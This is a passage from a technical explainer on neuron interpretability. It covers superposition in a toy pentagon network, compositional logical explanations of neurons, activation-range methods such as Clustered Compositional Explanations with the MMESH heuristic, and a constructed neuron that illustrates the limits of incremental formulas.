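Because the pentagon's weights are known, one can check exactly what a compositional explanation would recover from it. Number the features $f_0$ to $f_4$ in order around the pentagon, turn it so that $f_0$ lies along the first hidden value, and let each feature be simply off (0) or on (1). Then

$$h_1 = f_0 + 0.309\,(f_1+f_4) - 0.809\,(f_2+f_3).$$

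We can treat $h_1$ as a neuron that fires above some threshold, but this is an added assumption because the original network has no such threshold in its hidden layer.

With a threshold of 0.25 and only one feature active at a time, the neuron fires for $f_0$, $f_1$ or $f_4$. The formula "f0 OR f1 OR f4" describes this behavior exactly, and the neuron looks like an ordinary neuron with three meanings. The result is different when the threshold is raised to 0.6 and up to two features can be active.

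| Active features | $h_1$ | Fires above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ alone | 1.000 | Yes |
| $f_0$ with $f_1$ or $f_4$ | 1.309 | Yes |
| $f_1$ with $f_4$ | 0.618 | Yes |
| $f_1$ or $f_4$ alone | 0.309 | No |
| $f_0$ with $f_2$ or $f_3$ | 0.191 | No |
| Anything else | 0 or less | No |

The neuron now fires exactly when this formula holds:

(((f1 AND f4) OR f0) AND NOT f2) AND NOT f3

The features $f_1$ and $f_4$ can still make the neuron fire, but only together. The formula is exact only within the stated limit on active features. If $f_0$, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_4$ are all on, $h_1$ is 0.809 and the neuron fires, although the formula requires $f_2$ to be off.

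An exact description takes five concepts, but many studies allow at most three. The next table gives the IoU of the best formula at each length, first with all inputs equally common and then with rarer features. All three columns include only the 16 inputs with at most two active features.

| Formula | All inputs equally common | Features active 5% of the time | Features active 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
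| f0 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.971 |
| f0 AND NOT f2 | 0.600 | 0.913 | 0.981 |
| (f0 AND NOT f2) AND NOT f3 | 0.750 | 0.955 | 0.990 |
| ((f1 AND f4) OR f0) AND NOT f2 | 0.800 | 0.957 | 0.990 |
| All five concepts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best three-concept formula leaves out "f1 AND f4", the only combination that makes the neuron fire without $f_0$. If all inputs are equally common, the formula misses a quarter of the neuron's firing. A reader who saw the resulting IoU of 0.75 would suspect that something was missing.

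The pair $f_1$ and $f_4$ accounts for 1 in 22 firings when features are active 5 per cent of the time, but only 1 in 102 when they are active 1 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the single label "f0" scores 0.971, far above any score in the scene classifier, and the neuron appears to be dedicated to $f_0$. Sparsity also leads the network to pack five features into two dimensions, so the conditions that produce superposition also make it hard to detect by analysing strong activations.

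Allowing five concepts would not guarantee the right answer either. The exact formula has to begin with "f1 AND f4", which scores only 0.25 when all inputs are equally common. Thirteen other two-concept formulas score higher, so a beam search that keeps ten formulas would discard "f1 AND f4".

The second hidden value shows how little a perfect score may reveal. It is

$$h_2 = 0.951\,(f_1 - f_4) + 0.588\,(f_2 - f_3).$$

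At the same threshold of 0.6, with up to two active features, "(f1 AND NOT f3) AND NOT f4" describes its firing perfectly. Someone who studied only this neuron would conclude that it detects $f_1$, with two exceptions. But $f_1$ contributes to both hidden values, and the network reads it from the two together:

$$0.309\,h_1 + 0.951\,h_2 = f_1 + 0.309\,(f_0+f_2) - 0.809\,(f_3+f_4).$$

So a formula can describe exactly when a neuron fires without showing that the network spreads the feature over several neurons. Finding that out requires examining several neurons together, or how later layers use them.

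### Other routes to a polysemantic neuron

The toy network shows that neurons can become polysemantic when a network has fewer dimensions than features. Researchers have proposed variations of this explanation, as well as causes that don't involve a shortage of dimensions.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies the same shortage in a network with a different task, computing a weighted sum of squared features, and measures how much capacity the network gives its features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this measure is highest when the feature directions form a tight frame, covering all directions evenly, as the corners of a regular pentagon do. Sachan also repeated several of the experiments by Elhage and colleagues and found that the boundaries between the outcomes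 moved considerably with the choice of activation function, so the amount of sharing depends on more than the number of features and dimensions.

Chance in training is a more direct rival to superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found polysemanticity even when there was no shortage of dimensions, and *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attributes it to the random weights from which training starts. Those weights can happen to place one neuron close to several concepts at once, and the network might perform just as well without the overlap.

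Training the same network from several random starts could help separate accidental groupings of features from those caused by superposition. Accidental groupings should change from run to run, while those caused by superposition should be more stable, because in the toy network the arrangement depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occur together tend to end up at right angles, and features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions. A mixed result would be hard to interpret, since both causes could operate in one network.

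*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity in general to rotation, as in the earlier example with two features and two neurons. One of its examples is a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. The explanation works well for layers in which nothing singles out the coordinates. It is incomplete for layers where an activation function acts on each neuron, because it doesn't explain why training left the features at an angle to the neurons.

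In language models, some apparent polysemanticity may come from words that have several meanings. A neuron that fires for financial institutions and for river banks might just detect the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier studies of superposition did not check whether the inputs that activated a neuron shared a word form, which could distort their measurements. This is the same vertical-rails problem, in which the analyst's labels split a neuron's single meaning in two.

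### What mathematicians have proved

The toy results come from training runs, which show that superposition occurs but not how much is possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits for a simplified version in which every feature is either off or on. They ask when the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$ is positive for exactly the active features and zero for all the others. The sizes of the positive outputs don't matter.

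They give a simple test for whether this works for every combination of up to $k$ active features. For each feature, the $k$ largest positive overlaps with other features plus the sizes of the $k-1$ largest negative ones must total less than the squared length of the feature's direction. Positive overlaps can make an inactive feature look active, and negative ones can hide an active feature. When the condition holds, a single bias can prevent both errors.

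For the pentagon with directions of length 1, the total at $k=1$ is 0.309, and the test succeeds. At $k=2$ the total is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, and the test fails. It fails because the network estimates $f_0$ from $h_1$, which is 0.618 when $f_1$ and $f_4$ are on and $f_0$ is off, but only 0.191 when $f_0$ and $f_2$ are on. No threshold gets both cases right. The extra terms in the five-concept formula are errors in detecting $f_0$. The term "f1 AND f4" is a false alarm, while "NOT f2" and "NOT f3" mark inputs on which the neuron misses $f_0$. A researcher could easily mistake these errors for part of the neuron's meaning.

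Larger networks can handle more active features at once. For equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount (ignoring sign), the number of active features that a network can always recover grows with the square root of the number of dimensions $d$. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, the theorem guarantees that the network can recover any three active features. For matrices of random numbers, the guaranteed number is on the order of $\sqrt{d/\log n}$.

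These guarantees hold even for the worst possible combinations of features. If features switch on independently at random and their directions are suitably spread out, recovery succeeds with high probability for many more active features, up to the order of $d/\log n$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the same 50 features, showing that recovery works for one particular set of six.

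The theorems make superposition more plausible because they show that a layer can hold many more features than dimensions and still recover the active ones in one simple step. They do not show that training produces such weights. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the weights and biases in their proofs resemble those that other researchers found in trained toy networks, but the proofs assume that features are independent and either on or off, which is much simpler than anything in a language model.

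### Why superposition remains a hypothesis for language models

There are good reasons to expect superposition in large language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models contain information about people with modest public profiles, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Features this rare interfere little with one another when stored in superposition. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are plausibly rarer, which is consistent with the toy network's behavior.

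Sparse autoencoders provide more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as the sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list. Researchers have used them to extract millions of features from language models. Many have clearer meanings than individual neurons, and changing some of them alters the model's output in related ways. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite such work when they write of "ample evidence" for superposition in trained networks.

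Barez and colleagues describe the same evidence but don't think it settles the question. They object that sparse autoencoders and similar methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them doesn't show that a layer has more features than dimensions. The number of features an autoencoder lists also proves little, since the researcher chooses it before training, and a long list might split one feature of the model into several entries.

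Barez and colleagues have the stronger case, at least on what the evidence establishes. Superposition is the claim that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so testing it requires knowing how many features the model itself uses. In the toy network, Elhage and colleagues set that number to five. Researchers have no list of a language model's features, and they do not yet agree on a definition of "feature" that would let them make one.

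## One neuron described separately for each range of activation

The right formula for a neuron depends on the activation threshold above which it counts as firing. For the first hidden value of the pentagon, a three-concept formula was exact at one threshold, but a five-concept formula was needed at a higher one. Researchers studying trained networks had mostly used a single threshold, which only the top 0.5 per cent of activations exceed. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each.

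La Rosa and colleagues first checked whether the threshold matters in practice. For 100 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, they lowered the threshold in steps until the top 50 per cent of activations counted as firing. As the range widened, colours became more common in the formulas and objects became rarer. The researchers conclude that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation.

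Part of this shift has a simpler cause, which is that the IoU of two masks can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. If a neuron counts as firing at half of all locations, a concept that covers 1 per cent of all locations scores at most 0.02, so only very common concepts can score highly. La Rosa and colleagues reject an explanation based on size, because colours and objects have similar average areas. But average area doesn't account for how often a concept occurs, and "black" occurs in far more photographs than "windmill".

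A second comparison gives better evidence that strong and weak activations tend to occur on different things. It used equally large slices from the top and the bottom of the activations, so the masks were the same size, and the labels were still of different kinds.

### From activations to five masks

The method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, has five steps:

1. Collect all the non-zero activations of one neuron over the probing dataset.
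2. Sort them into five groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It assigns each value to the nearest of five centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
3. Take the lowest and highest value in each group as the two ends of a range.
4. Make a mask for each range that is on wherever the activation lies inside it.
5. Search for the formula with the highest IoU for each mask.

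Range 1 holds the lowest activations and range 5 the highest. No location belongs to two ranges, so the mask for range 3 excludes locations where the neuron's activation is above or below that range. Lowering the threshold instead would keep the strongest activations in every mask.

K-means uses only the activation values, not the images or labels, so its boundaries need not fall where the neuron's response changes from one concept to another. La Rosa and colleagues preferred it to ranges of equal size because those can split the activations for one concept between two masks, but k-means can do this too. According to La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), k-means was the only publicly available algorithm that could handle so much data.

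Using more ranges lowered the mean IoU, from 0.15 with five ranges to 0.09 with ten and 0.07 with fifteen. With many ranges, about three quarters of the labels were repeats from a neighbouring range.

### Ruling out formulas without comparing masks

Searching each range separately multiplies the computing time. Ordinary beam search took more than 60 minutes per neuron for a single range on one graphics card. At that rate, searching five ranges for all 512 neurons in the layer would take over 100 days.

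La Rosa and colleagues added a shortcut called MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic), which uses a few stored numbers to calculate an upper limit on each candidate formula's IoU. If that limit is lower than a score the search has already found, the search discards the candidate without comparing its mask with the neuron's.

The stored numbers for each concept in each image are the size of its mask, the number of firing locations it covers, and the corners of two rectangles. The outer rectangle is the smallest one that encloses the whole mask, and the inner rectangle is the largest one that fits inside it. MMESH then assumes the most favourable case for each operation:

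- **A OR B** matches at most the firing locations of A plus those of B. Its mask is at least as large as the two concept masks together, minus the area where their outer rectangles overlap.
- **A AND B** matches at most as many firing locations as the smaller of the two counts. Its mask covers at least the area where the inner rectangles overlap, because both concepts certainly hold there.
- **A AND NOT B** matches at most the firing locations of A. Its mask is at least as large as A's, minus the area where the outer rectangles overlap.

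Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations in an image. Concept A covers 200 locations, including 60 where the neuron fires, and concept B covers 150, including 40 where it fires. "A OR B" could match all 100. If only the sizes are known, B might lie entirely inside A, so the formula might cover only 200 locations and the highest possible score would be 100/200, or 0.50. But if the outer rectangles of A and B don't overlap, the formula must cover 350 locations, and the highest possible score is 100/350, or 0.29. A search that has already found a formula scoring 0.35 can discard this one. In practice, MMESH adds up the numbers for all the images before dividing.

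MMESH reduced the average number of formulas that the search had to compare in full from 39,656 to 129 per neuron, and the time per neuron fell to under two minutes. A version without the rectangles had to compare 5,990 formulas per neuron.

The ceiling is never too low, so MMESH always keeps the best formula within the beam, though it cannot recover formulas that the beam has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin later found better formulas for over 30 per cent of the neurons they tested in the highest activation range of a DenseNet, using a search that is far slower than MMESH when many concepts overlap.

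### How well the formulas fit each range

The main experiment used the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18, ADE20k's labels and formulas of up to three concepts. La Rosa and colleagues object to judging explanations by IoU alone, since longer formulas can raise it artificially, and report five other measures:

- **Activation coverage** is the share of the neuron's firing locations at which the formula holds.
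- **Detection accuracy** is the share of the formula's locations at which the neuron fires.
- **Sample coverage** starts from the images in which the formula holds somewhere, and gives the share in which the neuron fires on that area.
- **Explanation coverage** starts from the images in which the neuron fires, and gives the share in which the firing overlaps the formula's area.
- **Label masking** compares the neuron's activations before and after everything outside the formula's area is hidden from the network. A score of 1 means that the pattern of activations stays the same.

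In each case, "fires" means that the activation lies inside the range in question. The table gives averages over neurons.

| Range | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage | Label masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
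| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Activation coverage is the most direct measure of how much a formula leaves out. In the highest range, the formula covers 22 per cent of the locations where the neuron fires, compared with 15 per cent under the usual threshold. Explanation coverage is just as low. In about four fifths of the photographs that take a neuron into its highest range, the neuron doesn't fire anywhere in the formula's area. Missing labels and noise could account for some of these photographs, but in many others the neuron could be responding to combinations of concepts that a three-concept formula doesn't mention.

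Detection accuracy is also a poor target on its own. When La Rosa searched for the formulas with the highest detection accuracy, the average over the five ranges rose to 0.68, but activation coverage fell to 0.01. The search had found concepts so small that the neuron fired over most of their area, but they accounted for almost none of its firing. La Rosa expects a search for the highest activation coverage to fail in the opposite way, by choosing common colours that cover everything. IoU penalises both failures.

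The mean IoU, averaged over the five ranges, is 0.15, nearly twice the score for the top 0.5 per cent of activations. Ranges 1 and 2 account for most of the increase, and a high score is much easier to get there. If a range covers 30 per cent of all locations and a formula unrelated to the neuron holds at half of all locations, the two masks overlap by chance at 15 per cent of locations, which gives an IoU of 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. If both masks cover only 0.5 per cent of locations, the chance score is 0.0025. An IoU of 0.08 for the strongest activations is therefore much better evidence of a real relationship than 0.27 for the weakest.

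La Rosa and colleagues repeated the comparison on an AlexNet and a DenseNet trained on Places365, and on two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. The mean IoU in the highest range was between 0.05 and 0.11. Widening the highest range beyond 0.5 per cent did not lower the mean IoU in any of these networks, but sample coverage, detection accuracy and label masking all fell slightly in VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks.

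### Formulas that also fit untrained networks

The formulas for the lowest range also looked suspicious because many were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours with a very general concept, such as "black OR blue OR sky". The same few formulas turned up for most neurons.

La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks, whose weights are random, to test whether these formulas described anything the network had learned. Every range in the untrained networks got a formula of this kind. They call such formulas default labels, or default rules, because the search returns them when the activations have no particular relation to any concept. They call a range with a default label "unspecialized", and a range whose formula differs from a default only in its last concept "weakly specialized".

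| Share of unspecialized ranges | Range 1 | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 4 | Range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The difference between the networks comes from the activation function. The ResNet layer ends in a ReLU, so its lowest activations are those just above zero. The DenseNet layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative and the values near zero fall in the middle ranges. In both networks, the unspecialized activations are those closest to zero.

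The comparison with untrained networks is a useful control that the other measures could not replace. In range 1, sample and explanation coverage are close to 1 because a list of common colours applies to some part of almost every photograph. Label masking is also high because hiding everything except black, blue and grey areas often leaves much of the photograph visible.

But a default label doesn't prove that weak activations carry no information. If range 1 includes 30 per cent of all locations, a concept that covers 1 per cent of all locations has an IoU of at most 0.033, even if the neuron fires weakly everywhere the concept appears. The list of colours would still have a higher IoU. "Unspecialized" therefore describes only which short formula fits best.

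Another experiment suggests that the network uses these activations. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the predicted class changed. Masking range 1 changed the prediction for 9.7 per cent of images, masking any other range changed it for 11.6 to 13.8 per cent, and masking the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed it for 12.9 per cent. An explanation of only the strongest activations therefore omits responses that affect the output. The similar totals do not mean that one weak activation matters as much as one strong one, because the ranges contain different numbers of activations.

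### A neuron that changes subject

Neuron 368 of the ResNet-18 is the clearest example of what describing each range separately can reveal. Its formulas in different ranges refer to windmills, closets and amusement parks. A search of the highest range alone would have described one part of this behaviour, and readers would have had no reason to suspect the rest.

Neuron 455 also has different formulas in different ranges, but they all describe streets, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues call this pattern progressive specialization and report it for layers with a ReLU. The concepts tend to go from general ones such as "building" or "sky" in low ranges to smaller and more specific objects in high ranges.

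They also noticed that the weaker activations often lie around the objects that produce the strongest ones. Interpolation may therefore explain some of the pattern. The interpolated activation map passes through every value between a high value and a neighbouring zero, so a neuron that responds only to windmills would have a ring of intermediate activations around each windmill. The best formula for that ring might well be "sky". Repeating the search on photographs in which the neuron never reaches its highest range would show whether "sky" activates it without a windmill nearby.

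La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic when they considered all five ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31 per cent for the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective. Considering more ranges also inevitably raises the figure, because a neuron counts as polysemantic if its concepts are unrelated in any one range. If each of five ranges independently had a 31 per cent chance of this, 84 per cent of neurons would qualify. Real ranges are not independent, but the calculation shows that the figure could be this high even if weak activations were no more mixed than strong ones.

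### Middle activations at a network's output

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) tested whether activations below the maximum are useful in practice. They studied output neurons. Each gives the score for one class, so the concept it is supposed to detect is known.

In O'Mahony and colleagues' first experiment, a small network learned to classify white shapes on a black background. The training images were biased so that squares were often on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six test images with the highest "square" scores were all large squares, with no sign of the bias towards the left. They then drew six images at random from those with scores near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, which suggests that position had raised their "square" scores. Six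 images is a very small sample, but they report the same pattern at other levels of bias.

They then used images with scores near zero to correct biased networks. Their method removes images with doubtful labels and clusters the rest by their activations in the layer before the output. After a person looks at the clusters to see what has gone wrong, the method retrains the last layer on a more balanced selection.

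In one test, the network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1 per cent of the training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.8 to 85.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 95.4 to 90.9 per cent. In another test, with land birds and water birds on misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.4 to 87.8 per cent. An earlier method, GEORGE, clusters all the images without first selecting the middle scores. Its accuracy on the worst group was 53.7 per cent for the celebrities and 76.2 per cent for the birds. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the selection may not explain the whole gap.

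These results support looking below the highest activations, but they don't carry over directly to hidden neurons. An output score near zero means that the classification is uncertain, and misleading cues are likely to show there. A mid-range activation in a hidden layer has no such fixed meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

### Two combinations at the same strength

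Separate ranges can reveal parallel relationships if the combinations produce different strengths of activation. The earlier neuron fires for white tables and some flowers, but a single search chose "white AND table" and left out the flowers. If white tables produce activations around 8 and flowers around 3, and the two fall into separate ranges, "white AND table" matches the upper range perfectly. In the lower range, "flower" matches all 40 firing locations but also covers 100 others, so it scores 40/140, or 0.29. The explanation then includes both combinations.

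If white tables and flowers both produce activations around 8, they end up in the same mask. The search then leaves out the flowers again, for the same reason as before. More ranges would not help, since no boundary can separate equal values.

It is unclear how often trained networks have this problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that, in the language model GPT-2, the activations each topic produces in a neuron follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. Most of the polysemantic neurons it shows have curves with distinct averages and limited overlap, but in at least one the curves overlap completely. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), by contrast, reports that the groups of words and word fragments that activate a neuron overlap across its activation range instead of occupying separate segments, although the higher segments are more uniform.

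The two findings are compatible, because distributions can have distinct averages and still overlap substantially. If two equally common concepts produce bell-shaped distributions of activations with equal width and averages two standard deviations apart, even the best boundary leaves 16 per cent of each on the wrong side. K-means sets its boundaries without using the concepts and may do worse.

Some neurons respond strongly to unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds strongly to both apples and sports images. These two kinds of image activate partly different sets of other neurons in the same layer, so the layer's activations can be used to tell them apart even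 when this neuron's activation alone is not enough.

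## A constructed neuron that responds to two combinations at once

When two combinations of concepts activate a neuron equally strongly, dividing its activations into ranges doesn't separate them, so one formula has to describe both. The neuron in this section is made up, so we know its complete behaviour and can work out by hand how well each formula describes both combinations.

The constructed neuron fires at 100 locations, of which 50 are tables in dining rooms and 50 are lamps in bedrooms. The probing dataset also contains 50 tables and 50 lamps that are in neither kind of room, and the neuron does not fire at these. Each room label covers 200 locations. No location is both a table and a lamp, or in both a dining room and a bedroom.

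| Labels at the location | Number of locations | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| table, dining room | 50 | fires |
| lamp, bedroom | 50 | fires |
| table only | 50 | silent |
| lamp only | 50 | silent |
| dining room only | 150 | silent |
| bedroom only | 150 | silent |

All other locations are unlabelled and silent, so they don't affect any score.

### The best formula at each length

Each IoU below is the number of matched firing locations divided by 100 plus the extras.

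| Formula | Firing locations matched | Extras | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 50 | 50 | 1/3 |
| lamp | 50 | 50 | 1/3 |
| dining room | 50 | 150 | 1/5 |
| bedroom | 50 | 150 | 1/5 |
| table AND dining room | 50 | 0 | 1/2 |
| lamp AND bedroom | 50 | 0 | 1/2 |
| table OR lamp | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 100 | 50 | 2/3 |
| (lamp AND bedroom) OR table | 100 | 50 | 2/3 |

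Among one-concept formulas, "table" and "lamp" tie with a score of 1/3. Among two-concept formulas, three tie at 1/2, and each would give a reader a different idea of the neuron. "Table AND dining room" and "lamp AND bedroom" each describe one half of its behaviour exactly and omit the other. "Table OR lamp" includes both objects but neither room, so half the area it covers doesn't activate the neuron.

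With three concepts, the best score is 2/3, and two formulas reach it. Each covers all the firing locations but specifies the room for only one object. Someone who saw only "(table AND dining room) OR lamp" would think the neuron detects lamps and also responds to some tables. Joining the two formulas with AND would give a perfect mask, because the extra locations in one are lamps and those in the other are tables, but a search that returns a single three-concept formula doesn't reveal this.

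Formulas like these occur in practice. La Rosa and Gilpin report that beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp" for unit 56 of the scene classifier, with an IoU of 0.045, although a better formula of the same length exists.

### How a search gets stuck at one half

Suppose a search keeps only one formula at each step, and that it happens to keep "table OR lamp" from the three-way tie. It then tries to add a room:

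- AND with either room gives 50 matches and no extras, for a score of 1/2.
- OR with either room gives 100 matches and 250 extras, for a score of 2/7.
- AND NOT with either room gives 50 matches and 100 extras, for a score of 1/4.

The score therefore stays at 1/2 with three concepts, and adding a fourth doesn't raise it. To match the neuron, "dining room" must restrict only tables, but in "(table OR lamp) AND dining room" it also restricts lamps. There are no lamps in dining rooms, so this formula excludes every lamp.

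If the search had kept "table AND dining room" instead, adding "OR lamp" would have raised its score to 2/3. A beam of two would be enough to guarantee this, as long as the equivalent formulas "table OR lamp" and "lamp OR table" didn't fill both places. With a realistic vocabulary, though, many other formulas compete for places in the beam.

The example doesn't depend on the exact tie. If only 40 tables and 40 lamps were outside the two rooms, "table OR lamp" would score 100/180, or 0.56, and beat both of the other two-concept formulas. A search with a beam of one would then always choose it and get stuck there, while the best three-concept formulas would score 100/140, or 0.71.

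### Why more concepts don't help

Even a search that misses nothing can't get above 2/3 with an incremental formula over these four concepts, however long the formula is. The proof needs only the last step that changes the formula's mask. If there is no such step, the mask is that of a single concept, which scores at most 1/3. Otherwise the step is one of these:

- **OR table, or OR lamp.** The final mask contains every location of the added concept, including 50 where the neuron is silent. Even if it matches all 100 firing locations, its IoU is at most 100/150, or 2/3.
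- **OR dining room, or OR bedroom.** The final mask contains at least 150 silent locations, so its IoU is at most 100/250, or 2/5.
- **AND any of the four.** The final mask lies inside the added concept. Each concept covers only 50 of the firing locations, so the IoU is at most 50/100, or 1/2.
- **AND NOT any of the four.** The final mask lies outside the concept and so misses the 50 firing locations where that concept holds. The IoU is again at most 1/2.

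Whatever the earlier steps produce, the last step applies a single concept to all of it. With any of the four concepts, this either includes at least 50 locations where the neuron is silent or loses 50 where it fires.

A computer could confirm the result for formulas that use each concept at most once, because there are only 904 of them by La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule. The proof also covers formulas that repeat a concept.

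Formulas for the made-up neuron are limited to a score of 2/3 at every length from three upwards. La Rosa and Gilpin remark that the maximum reachable score would converge to 1 if formulas could be arbitrarily long. This can be true of the deliberately optimistic estimate that guides their search, but not of the formulas themselves.

If a researcher allowed ten concepts for this neuron, the search would still stop at three, because no fourth concept raises the score. This would show only that adding one more concept at the end doesn't help, though a researcher could easily take it as evidence that the explanation is complete.

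### Formulas that fit perfectly

If we allow brackets anywhere, a formula with four concepts can reach an IoU of 1. Here are two that do:

(table AND dining room) OR (lamp AND bedroom)

(table OR lamp) AND (dining room OR bedroom)

The formulas "(table AND dining room) OR (lamp AND bedroom)" and "(table OR lamp) AND (dining room OR bedroom)" have the same mask because the dataset contains no tables in bedrooms and no lamps in dining rooms. But they describe different neurons. The first responds to two specific combinations, which are parallel relationships in the sense used here. The second responds to either object in either room, which someone might reasonably summarise as "household furnishings" and count as a single meaning. A perfect score therefore doesn't settle whether the neuron is polysemantic. A photograph of a table in a bedroom would help, since only the second formula covers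 it.

The formula "(table OR bedroom) AND (lamp OR dining room)" also scores 1, though it is hard to read as a description of anything. It can differ from the formula with two specific combinations only at locations that are both a table and a lamp, or that are in both a dining room and a bedroom.

A network could build such a neuron from four input features, one for each concept. Suppose the neuron adds them with a weight of 1 each and fires when the total exceeds 1.5. Tables in dining rooms and lamps in bedrooms give a total of 2, and every other location in the dataset gives 1 or 0, so the neuron fires at exactly the right 100 locations. It would also fire for a table in a bedroom, which doesn't occur in the dataset.

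No choice of weights avoids this problem completely. Let the weights be $w_T$, $w_D$, $w_L$ and $w_B$, for table, dining room, lamp and bedroom, and let $t$ be the threshold. To fire for both of the original combinations, the neuron needs

$$w_T + w_D > t \quad\text{and}\quad w_L + w_B > t.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $w_T + w_D + w_L + w_B > 2t$. The two mixed combinations, table with bedroom and lamp with dining room, together use the same four weights, so the sum for at least one of them must also exceed $t$. A neuron that responds to the two original combinations and to neither mixed one therefore needs an input that already combines concepts, such as a feature for "table in a dining room" from an earlier layer. If the inputs are four separate features, the formula with two separate combinations cannot be right for all new photographs.

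Allowing more bracketings makes the search larger. With the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used, there are about 40 trillion ways to write an incremental formula of four different concepts, and about as many ways to write one that joins two bracketed pairs. A beam search could avoid most of this work by joining only its ten best pairs, which adds at most 300 candidates. That would be enough for the made-up neuron, because "table AND dining room" and "lamp AND bedroom" are both among the best pairs, but it would fail for a neuron whose pairs score badly on their own.

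### Incremental formulas as decision lists

The limit on incremental formulas is easier to understand in terms of decision lists, which Rivest (1987) introduced in *Learning Decision Lists*. A decision list classifies an object by applying a series of tests in a fixed order. The first test the object passes determines the answer, and an object that passes none gets a default answer.

Any incremental formula can be turned into a decision list by reading it backwards. A final "OR X" becomes "if X, on". A final "AND NOT X" becomes "if X, off", and a final "AND X" becomes "if not X, off". For "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", this gives:

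1. If the location is a lamp, on.
2. Otherwise, if it is not in a dining room, off.
3. Otherwise, if it is a table, on.
4. Otherwise, off.

Each test checks for one concept, and the first test passed decides the answer, which is why the constructed neuron is a problem. If the list begins with "lamp", it must give the same answer for all lamps, although the neuron fires for only half of them, and no later test can correct the mistake. Beginning with any of the other three concepts causes the same problem, because the neuron fires in only part of each one's area.

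Testing two concepts at a time removes the difficulty. The decision list "if table and dining room, on; otherwise, if lamp and bedroom, on; otherwise, off" describes the neuron exactly. Rivest proved more generally that a decision list with at most $k$ concepts per test can express any formula made of ANDs of at most $k$ concepts (or their negations), joined by OR. Describing the neuron therefore requires only tests on pairs of concepts, which an incremental formula can't provide.

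Mathematicians have also worked out which patterns cause the trouble. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018), in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions*, study formulas that use each variable at most once, and ask which of them are equivalent to a nested formula, one built by adding a single variable at a time. Their nested formulas are slightly more general than compositional explanations because they also allow OR NOT. They prove that a nested version exists unless fixing some of the variables as true or false leaves one of two patterns, possibly with some variables negated:

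$$(x \wedge y) \vee (z \wedge u), \qquad (x \vee y) \wedge (z \vee u).$$

Here $\wedge$ means AND and $\vee$ means OR, so each of the perfect formulas given above has one of these two forms. The proof about the last step is still needed, because the theorem concerns formulas that must agree on all 16 combinations of four labels, and only seven of these occur in the dataset, counting unlabelled locations. An incremental formula could in principle match the neuron on those seven and be wrong on the other nine. The proof rules this out because it uses only locations in the dataset.

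### An extra label that hides both combinations

Now suppose that the 50 tables and 50 lamps outside the two rooms are in offices, and that annotators add the label "office" to them. The neuron hasn't changed, but a formula with three concepts now describes its firing perfectly:

(table OR lamp) AND NOT office

This doesn't contradict the proof, which relied on each of the four original concepts covering half of the firing locations. "Office" covers none of them, so adding "AND NOT office" can remove all 100 extras of "table OR lamp" without losing any matches.

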